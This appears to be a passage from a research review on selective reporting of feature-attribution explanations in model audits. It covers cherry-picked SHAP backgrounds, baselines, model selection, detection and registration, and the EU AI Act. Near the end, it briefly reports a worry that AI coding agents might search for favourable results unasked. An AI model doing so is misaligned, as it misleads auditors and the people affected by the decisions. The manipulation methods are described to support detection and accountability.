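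No published study seems to report R itself for a realistic set of attribution settings. The figure of 0.88 shows what a search could do under favourable conditions, but it isn't an estimate of how often a search would succeed.

### Choosing whom to compare with

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they don't. A team debugging its own model can benefit from several explanations, since each may suggest a different fault. A bank that must explain a refusal to an applicant who might sue has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest. The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of explanation method, the method's parameters, the exact model it trains and the background data, which the paper calls reference data.

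Their toy case varies only the reference data and keeps the model, the person and the method the same. It contains two population groups, which they suggest thinking of as men and women, and a label for whether each person gets credit. They compute SHAP scores for one member of Group 1, first with Group 1 as the reference data and then with both groups. The change moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

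The data are invented, so the example can't show how often this happens in practice. But the last row of the loan table, where the background matches the applicant on the protected feature, suggests why it can happen. Choosing such a background is also easy to defend to a non-specialist, because comparing like with like sounds fair.

An auditor can also get a more reassuring explanation by changing how the data record a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data on people in Virginia, keeping the income classifier and the SHAP method fixed. For one person, age originally had a score of 0.99 and ranked first. When the researchers divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, the score fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth. Across the experiments, when age had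 ranked first, it frequently dropped by three to five places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the score for race to nearly zero.

With wider age ranges, more people in the background data have the same recorded age as the applicant. If three-quarters of the background people fall in the applicant's range, three-quarters of SHAP's replacements leave the age unchanged. This partly reproduces what happens when a baseline matches the input.

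Analysts often group ages for ordinary reasons, such as privacy or readability, so equal ranges are easy to justify. The same study used an optimiser to find the ranges that hid age most effectively while barely changing the predictions. These ranges generally hid age better than equal ones, but an auditor would find it harder to explain why one ended at, say, 43.

### Fool SHAP

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, tested a stronger manipulation of background data in a simulated audit. The auditor has found that a company's model gives different average outputs to two groups. The company replies that the difference comes from acceptable features that happen to be associated with group membership, such as physical strength in hiring for a job that involves heavy lifting. To check this, the auditor computes

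Φᵢ = the average of φᵢ(f, x, z), with x drawn from one group and z from the other,

where φᵢ(f, x, z) is feature i's Shapley value for person x with person z as the only background record. Added up over all features, these averages equal the difference between the two groups' mean outputs. A large value for the sensitive feature would mean that the model uses it directly.

The auditor can query the model and already has its outputs for everyone in the company's data. Citing privacy, however, the company shares only a sample of 200 full records from each group. It prepares the samples as follows:

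1. Draw the first group's sample honestly.
2. For every record z in the second group, calculate the score that the sensitive feature would get with z as the only background record.
3. Give each record a weight. Choose the weights to bring the sensitive feature's average score towards zero while keeping the model's outputs for the weighted group close to its real outputs.
4. Vary the balance between these two aims, run the auditor's tests on trial samples, and keep the most effective weights that would rarely be caught.
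5. Draw the second group's sample using those weights, and present it as random.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on neural networks and two kinds of tree ensemble. The sensitive feature was race in data on criminal defendants, gender in census records, age in data on a Portuguese bank's customers, and the share of white residents in data on US communities. The median attack reduced the size of the sensitive feature's score by about 90% for the defendants and the bank customers, and by about 50% for the other two datasets. In one census example, gender moved from the most negative score to sixth place.

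The auditor's two statistical tests compared the average and overall distribution of the model's outputs for each sample with those for the whole group. The tests raised a false alarm on at most 5% of unmanipulated samples, as intended, but consistently failed to detect manipulated ones. The auditor could also rerun SHAP on the supplied records and get the reported scores, so reproducing the scores did not protect against manipulation.

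This is evidence of how much background data can change an explanation, but the company isn't choosing among defensible settings, because it presents a weighted sample as a random one. The experiment's brute-force comparison is closer to honest selection. It repeatedly drew ordinary random samples for the same computing time, about 30 to 180 seconds, and kept the one with the smallest score, but its reductions were much smaller.

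Suppose the sensitive feature's true average score is −0.10, and its scores for single background records have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 200 records then has a standard error of 0.10/√200, or about 0.007. If an auditor drew 1,000 random samples of that size and kept the most favourable, its average would typically be about −0.077, which is about 3.2 standard errors from the true value and 23% smaller in magnitude. A 90% reduction would need a sample almost 13 standard errors away, which an auditor could never expect to find by redrawing.

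An auditor who wants a reassuring explanation without making a false statement gains more by choosing a different comparison population than by redrawing samples from the same one. Switching to approved applicants, for example, can change the scores much more than a new random seed, and the auditor can still describe the comparison group accurately. Redrawing is more useful for reordering nearly tied features, which takes only a small change in scores.

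### Evidence on gradient methods

Almost all of this evidence concerns SHAP. No published study seems to have measured how often a search over noise levels or Integrated Gradients baselines finds settings that hide a protected feature.

The closest work is *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which uses Integrated Gradients to compare the reasons behind credit decisions for pairs of people. It requires the same baseline for both members of a pair. If the model's slopes are roughly constant, the baseline then cancels out of the comparison, and for a feature k other than the protected one,

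IGₖ(x) − IGₖ(x̃) ≈ (xₖ − x̃ₖ) · ∂f/∂xₖ,

where x and x̃ are the two people. Without this rule, two applicants with identical incomes could get different scores for income. In the loan model, an income of 1 scores 1 against a baseline of 0 and −1 against a baseline of 2, so income would appear to explain a difference between people who earn the same. The rule prevents this problem in comparisons, but each person's own scores still depend on the baseline.

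In a linear model, Integrated Gradients averaged over a set of baselines gives the same scores as SHAP with that set as background data, so the loan table applies to both methods. In models with curves or interactions, the scores can differ, so the SHAP effects that Laberge and colleagues measured may not be the same size for Integrated Gradients. In any model, Integrated Gradients still gives a feature a score of zero when its baseline value matches its input value.

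The inference is weaker for the noise level in SmoothGrad. The sine example proves that changing σ can take a feature from the largest attribution to almost none, and Bansal and colleagues found large changes on photographs. But neither result shows how often a lender's model contains a protected feature whose effect oscillates in a way that smoothing would hide. The SHAP experiments offer little guidance here because noise levels have no counterpart to a comparison group.

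### Selecting among models

The manipulations above do not change the trained model. A provider can also train many models of similar accuracy and use the one with the most convenient explanation. The attribution may then describe that model correctly, but the provider will have chosen the model before the audit began.

Sharma and colleagues call this X-hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. On 23 datasets, they trained a standard random forest and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then ran an hour-long automated search for other models. In about a third of the datasets, that feature stayed in the top three for every model more accurate than the random forest. In a similar share, it dropped out of the top three for almost all of the more accurate models.

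They also ran a directed search for models with both high accuracy and a small SHAP score. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them and 55 minutes for the other, a German credit dataset. A longer search covered the four most important features in each dataset and failed to find a suitable model within 12 hours for 20 of the 92 features. The team chose features for their importance, whether or not they were protected, so these figures show what is technically possible rather than how easily a provider could hide discrimination.

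Features were vulnerable when they were redundant with others, because equally accurate models can then rely on different features. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all the input features were independent, nobody could change their SHAP values without affecting accuracy. Even then, an auditor could still change the scores by selecting settings, because a background drawn from the same group as the case being explained gives the protected feature a score of zero.

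In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured reach, the closest published counterpart to R. Reach is the share of people for whom at least one model of nearly equal accuracy reverses the decision. They trained several thousand models for each of four datasets and compared them with a reference model chosen in good faith. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

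| Dataset | Models within 1% of the reference | Reach | Models within 5% | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 56 | 12.8% | 1,972 | 61.9% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 275 | 38.4% | 1,405 | 75.8% |
| Adult income | 90 | 4.6% | 700 | 18.3% |
| German credit | 26 | 48.5% | 294 | 68.5% |

These figures count reversed decisions, so they don't measure rates of reassuring explanations. They do show how much correlation between models limits a search. If the home-equity models reversed decisions independently and at the same rate for everyone, going from 56 models to 1,972 would raise the share of people whose decision at least one model reversed from 12.8% to 99%. The actual share was 61.9%, even though the looser tolerance also admitted less accurate models, which should differ more from the reference.

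Chou and colleagues then required the models to pass further checks on ranking accuracy, calibration and the difference in favourable decisions between groups. At the 1% tolerance, reach fell from 38.4% to 22.9% for the defendants and from 48.5% to 35.0% for German credit. Performance checks can narrow the choice of models because models differ in performance. They can't help choose between two baselines applied to the same model, because the baseline doesn't change the model's performance.

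### Altering the model or the input

Goethals and colleagues distinguish choices made at the explanation stage from attacks that change the model or the data. Among the attacks they review, Slack and colleagues modified biased classifiers so that their decisions stayed biased while LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues made nearly invisible changes to images that drastically changed the saliency map without changing the model's output. Bordt and colleagues cite work by Anders and colleagues showing that extra variables in the data can be used to manipulate gradient-based explanations. Such attacks leave evidence an investigator can find, such as unusual code or an altered image. An auditor who only selects a setting uses the real model, the real input and ordinary software, so the unreported runs may be the only evidence of the selection.

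### Selecting without meaning to

An auditor can select a reassuring explanation without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose the auditor expects the bank's model to be fair. If the first attribution ranks income highest, the auditor writes it up. If it ranks postcode highest, the auditor suspects a mistake, changes the background data and runs the method again. Each check is reasonable, but the auditor checks only the alarming results. If each setting independently has a 30% chance of giving a reassuring result, and the auditor tries up to two more settings after an alarming one, the chance of a reassuring report rises to 66%.

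A cancer study shows how a routine choice can determine the findings even when nobody prefers a particular answer. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in how strongly they penalised large weights and in how the patients were split between training and testing. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits for strongly penalised models, but in none for weakly penalised models. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised models.

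Bensmail then simulated 350 researchers who each fitted models over a range of penalties, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the single model it most resembled. The closest model depended mainly on where the researcher had centred the range of penalties (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range.

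This is selection among models, and the simulated researchers had no motive, but it suggests a problem for an auditor who averages over several settings to avoid choosing one. The auditor must still choose which noise levels or baselines to include, and the average may mostly reflect the middle of that range.

### Where selection fails

If a model is close to a weighted sum, an auditor has fewer explanations to choose from, because the noise level no longer matters and the effect of the baseline has known limits. In the loan model, an applicant with x₂ = 1 gets a score between −2 and 0 for the protected feature under any baseline value from 0 to 1, so the auditor can reduce the reported penalty to zero but can't make it look like an advantage.

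The design of the comparison can prevent the choice of background records from changing the sensitive feature's average score. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues simulated, every background record comes from the other group. If the model were linear, each record would give the sensitive feature the same score, equal in size to its full weight, so no choice of sample could change the average. Selecting background records does change the average for neural networks and tree ensembles, because the sensitive feature's effect in them varies with the other features.

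Using one setting for every case also makes it harder to select a reassuring explanation. If an auditor always sets the protected feature's baseline to 1, everyone in group 1 scores zero, but everyone in group 0 scores +2, which reveals that the model treats the groups differently. If the audit covers only refusals, though, and nearly all of those come from group 1, few +2 scores will appear. A single setting also doesn't help if someone picked it for its results. The same-group background, for example, gave reassuring explanations for all four refused applicants.

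Strong effects tend to survive random variation. In German Credit and Diabetes, an auditor who only changed the random seed would usually fail to displace the leading feature. But even a strong feature can lose its attribution when the baseline matches its value, as the loan model shows.

A reader who can query the model has the best protection. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner needs this access even to check that an explanation relates to the model, and that anyone who has it should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. The examiner, rather than the provider, can then choose which people to compare. Bordt and colleagues leave open which legal requirements an examiner could assess through queries alone. Many people affected by a decision, including most applicants refused a loan, can't query the model.

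## How selective reporting can be detected or prevented

How much someone can find out about selective reporting depends mostly on what they have access to. A refused applicant usually receives only the explanation, while a regulator may also be able to query the model, rerun the provider's code or compare the audit with a plan registered beforehand.

### Cherry-picking, defined and tested

The most detailed study of detection concerns counterfactual explanations, which tell people what changes to their details would have reversed a decision. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues start with all the explanations that a provider's models and methods could produce for one person, and the provider's rule for ranking them, such as preferring the fewest changes. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one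 ranks above it.

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The explanation with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. A provider that would rather not mention gender could instead report an explanation with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. This explanation is cherry-picked, because it takes three changes instead of two. But the provider can claim to have chosen the explanation with the smallest distance after rescaling each feature, which is also a respectable rule. By that rule the second explanation is better, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for hiding the rule that was used and disclosing one picked after seeing the explanations.

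One study considered three levels of access and used US census records to test the two that give the auditor the most information. At the highest level, the auditor has the model, the code, the seeds and the provider's stated rule for choosing explanations. The simulated provider ran a search program with ten seeds per person and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to prefer the smallest distance, the auditor could rerun the search and find better explanations that the provider had passed over. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor found no evidence of this in the first ten people, but found it in eight of the first 100. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

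At the middle level, the auditor lacks some of this information, often the seeds, and so can't rebuild the provider's list of explanations, but might look for explanations of suspiciously low quality. Hinns and colleagues measured quality by how many features the explanations changed, how close they stayed to the original person and how plausible they were. They varied the seeds of the model and the search, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations with the ban needed fewer changes than those without it. The search stops at the first explanation that works, so removing some options can lead it to one with fewer changes. Changing the seed often affected the quality scores more than the ban did, so the scores failed to reveal selection.

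At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations and can rarely prove anything. One exception is when the claimed type of model could not have produced those explanations. For example, a bank might say it uses a linear scorecard while its explanations imply that it approves men only above €50,000 and women only below that amount, which no linear model can do.

Applying these results to attribution settings is an inference, and detection is probably harder there. Counterfactuals can be ranked by how few changes they make, but attributions have no accepted equivalent, so an auditor can't call one cherry-picked because another ranks higher. An auditor can also check a counterfactual with one query, by making the changes and seeing whether the decision flips, whereas an attribution gives no equally definite prediction to test.

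### What more access reveals

A provider can train many ordinary models and keep the most convenient one, as described earlier, or it can train one model and then edit its parameters. Chou and colleagues studied such edits in tree ensembles. They found edits whose effects add up for one target person and cancel out for everyone else in the data used to check accuracy. With these edits, they could reverse almost any single decision in four datasets while keeping the error score within 1% of the reference model's.

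The table gives their verdicts on both kinds of manipulation. The last column extends the reasoning to attribution settings, which they did not study.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model selected from many | Attribution setting selected from many (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also queries to the model | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
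| Also training data and code | Detected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also a plan registered beforehand | Detected | Detected | Detected, if the plan fixes the setting |

The verdicts assume that providers avoid outright lies, which can bring severe penalties, but describe what they did in vague terms such as "model search". Rerunning the disclosed code exposes an edit because it produces the original model, not the edited one, but it doesn't expose selection because the code does produce the selected model.

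Rerunning the provider's script reproduces the reported attribution scores but doesn't reveal any runs the provider threw away. However, an auditor with access to the model can run other settings and check whether the conclusion holds, without having to prove that the provider reported selectively. For SHAP or LIME, they can do this by querying the model, without having the model file.

### Disclosing every setting

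Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who reports an attribution:

1. The model, its training data and the output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs, clipping and scaling.
3. The baseline or comparison data.
4. What replaces a removed feature.
5. The path or sampling scheme.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples, the seeds and the estimated error.
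8. The result of a randomisation check.
9. At least one faithfulness score and one stability score.
10. Known weaknesses that apply to the case.

Their two filled-in examples are only a paragraph each. One describes a SHAP explanation of a credit-risk model with 14 input columns, using 1,000 comparison records from the training data. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which can affect their SHAP scores.

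A reader with this information can recognise a baseline that matches the applicant, repeat the calculation and object. This is much more useful than being told only that the developer used SHAP. But none of the items covers how many other settings the auditor tried, or whether the auditor chose this one before seeing the scores. An auditor could honestly complete all ten items while using the comparison group that hid the protected feature in the loan model. The credit example also reports no sampling error because the software computes exact SHAP values. The values are exact for those 1,000 records, but another draw of 1,000 could give different scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the list as a proposal, not a ratified standard.

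### Fixing the settings in advance

Registering a plan before running the method prevents an auditor from choosing a new setting for each decision. In the previous section's notation, this reduces the share of reassuring explanations from R, where each case gets its best setting, to F(H), where one setting is used throughout. A useful plan would specify the model version, the cases, the question, the method, every setting and seed, the result that would count as a concern, and what happens if a run fails.

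Registration has two weaknesses. First, a provider with its own model can try every setting privately and register the most favorable one. Second, some settings are reassuring for nearly everyone, so F(H) can be close to 100%, as it was for the same-group background. Drawing fresh cases after registration helps when a setting happened to suit the old cases, but not when it systematically hides the feature.

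An outsider with no stake in the result could choose the settings instead. But if the outsider announces them before the provider commits to a model, the provider can look for a model that gives harmless scores under those settings. It is safer for the provider to commit first, for example by publishing a hash of the model file, which is a short code that changes if the file is altered. The outsider then chooses the settings and draws the seeds. In the earlier example of 20 independent settings that each had a 0.1 chance of being reassuring, picking one at random gives a 0.1 chance of a reassuring result, while searching all 20 gives a 0.88 chance of finding at least one. An outsider can still choose badly, or choose settings to please whoever appoints them.

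Chou and colleagues think registration suits one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court, and point to drug trials, where the FDA requires companies to specify their statistical analysis in advance. For models that a company updates constantly, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that people in a dispute can examine the model that made the decision. They also worry that AI coding agents could search for a favourable result without being asked to. An agent could do the same with attributions, so the registered plan should cover its runs and the auditor should keep the agent's logs.

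Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the set of seeds in advance and stating computing budgets in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time.

### Reporting the range

An auditor can also report the results for all defensible settings, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. They applied the method to a study that linked countries' trade with China to their news coverage of China. Six decisions gave 144 combinations. All the estimates were positive, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

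This invented example uses SHAP values to explain a loan refusal. Positive values push towards refusal. Under the bank's policy, postcode is a concern if it is one of the top two reasons.

| Comparison data | Postcode | Income | Missed payments | Debts | Rank of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Approved applicants | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 2 |
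| Last year's applicants | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Applicants from the same district | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 4 |
| One median applicant | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Average of the five | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 3 |

An auditor who compared the refused applicant only with others from the same district would conclude that postcode played almost no part in the decision. A range report would show that postcode scored between 0.02 and 0.30, ranked anywhere from first to last, and was among the top two reasons under three of the five settings. The auditor could then no longer clear the model and would have to report that the explanation is inconclusive. Someone would probably also ask why the same-district comparison gives such a low score, which happens because those applicants have nearly the same postcodes as the refused applicant.

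Averaging, by contrast, gives another reassuring result, because postcode comes third in the last row and the disagreement is no longer visible. Averaging makes sense across seeds, where each run estimates the same quantity with random error. Comparisons with approved applicants and with neighbours estimate different quantities, so it is hard to say what their average means.

A range depends on which settings the auditor includes. Leaving out the first three rows would make postcode look harmless. Adding four more versions of the same-district comparison would leave the range at 0.02 to 0.30 but turn "three settings of five" into "three of nine". An examiner who wants to find a problem could widen the range by adding one unusual baseline. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the list of settings in advance, since choosing it gives the researcher another way to influence the result.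 The auditor should also remove settings that don't fit the question. If the allegation is that postcode affected the refusal, the same-district row doesn't fit, and removing it changes the range to 0.08 to 0.30.

Running every combination of settings can take a lot of compute. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, show how to explore many combinations with fewer runs. They fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to predict the results of untried settings, and choose the next runs to reduce the total uncertainty. With 96 runs, they compared two algorithms for training an image network and found that which one did better depended almost entirely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A search for the best result would have concentrated on one region of settings and could have missed this. An auditor using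 this method would need to run settings near the predicted extremes, because a prediction that postcode might rank first is weak evidence against a bank.

### Planting a feature

An auditor can also test a setting by adding a known cue to the kind of data that the audited model uses, training a model to rely on that cue, and checking whether the attribution reveals it. The known-answer benchmarks discussed earlier instead use models built for the purpose.

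Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They then put the tag on other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to the pre-puberty group. They classified networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the cue, and used those below 10% as normal controls. They repeated this with stripes and a blurred background, and on knee X-rays and dog photographs.

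When the network relied on the tag, heatmaps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67. But they also often highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For dog photographs, the raw gradient map matched the ideal tag map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that used the tag (0.71). All the methods did poorly on the blur.

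Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the classifier with the planted cue, the median rating was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been told about possible cues, and 4 among people who saw no explanation. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject a faulty model.

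Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these similarity scores, giving an artificial example in which heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for detecting the cue. They instead trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network a heatmap came from. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures from the affected class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the cue, but often in forms that people can't see. Few auditors could use this method on a bank's model, because they would have to train 200 versions of it.

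These experiments compare explanation methods, so using them to judge settings is an inference, though a fairly direct one. An auditor could retrain a copy of the bank's model with a planted postcode marker, apply the provider's exact settings and see where the marker ranks. If everyone in the comparison data matches the applicant on the marker, it will score zero, which will expose the problem. The auditor should also run a copy without the marker to catch false alarms. It would also help to vary the marker's strength, as *Hide and Seek* (2026) does for image concepts, using four levels. A correlation over four points is weak evidence, but a score that rises steadily with the model's reliance on the marker is more convincing than one success.

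Passing the test doesn't prove that the provider's settings are adequate. The retrained copy is a different model, and a setting that reveals an obvious marker may miss a weaker combination of proxies. A provider that runs the test itself can also choose a cue that its settings detect easily.

### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues advised ignoring the provider's explanations and testing the decisions. For the loan model, this takes two queries and involves no baseline, noise level or comparison group that anyone could choose selectively.

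The test is much weaker when the model uses proxies. Suppose a bank's model never reads ethnic origin but uses postcode, and it approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 210 of 500 from another. Changing the entry for ethnic origin would reverse no decisions, but comparing outcomes reveals approval rates of 60% and 42%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. Chou and colleagues note that New York City requires audits of hiring tools to report this kind of ratio, and that US federal guidelines on hiring use four-fifths as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. The ratio can't show whether postcode or a legitimate factor such as income caused the gap. The auditor could compare applicants with similar incomes, but would have to judge which differences are legitimate, because no calculation can settle that.

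Changing one entry can also produce an unrealistic person, such as a man with a period of maternity leave in his employment history. The first step of *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, avoids this by using real texts. It looks at texts that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label is the opposite of what the cue would suggest. Suppose a lender's model reads letters from borrowers who went on to repay, and flags as bad risks 60 of the 200 letters that contain the word "divorced" (30%) and 160 of the 800 that don't (20%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about once in a thousand times. Other details that tend to accompany divorce could still explain the gap, so *UNMASK* uses the comparison only to choose cues for tests on altered texts.

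A provider could also show the auditor one model and use another. Replaying a random sample of logged decisions through the audited model would help expose this, provided the logs are genuine.

The main argument for keeping attributions is that a direct test can only check for a problem the auditor already suspects, while an attribution might point to one nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point, at least for images. On an application form with 15 columns, an auditor can test each column in turn, and then the likely groups of proxies. Photographs and long texts present too many possibilities to test this way, so attributions may still be a sensible way to generate suspicions to test directly.

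Comparing outcomes by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many providers don't record ethnic origin. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act now let providers and deployers of AI systems in general process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

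### What the EU AI Act requires

Two provisions of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, come closest to governing explanations. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions attribution methods or their noise, baseline or masking settings.

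According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Those rules will apply to creditworthiness models from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep an existing scoring model outside Article 13 for some time.

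Article 86 is in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The right to an explanation therefore appears to apply already, but this is uncertain in practice because the right covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

Technical standards could specify attribution settings, but it is unclear whether any existing standard does. Legal 500 reports that the late arrival of the Act's harmonised standards was one reason for the delay. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards from several sectors, along with 11 court rulings, using a language model to search and people to check the results. Every sector required some documentation, and most allowed regulators or courts to ask for data or code in some cases.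 None required anyone to register an analysis plan in advance.
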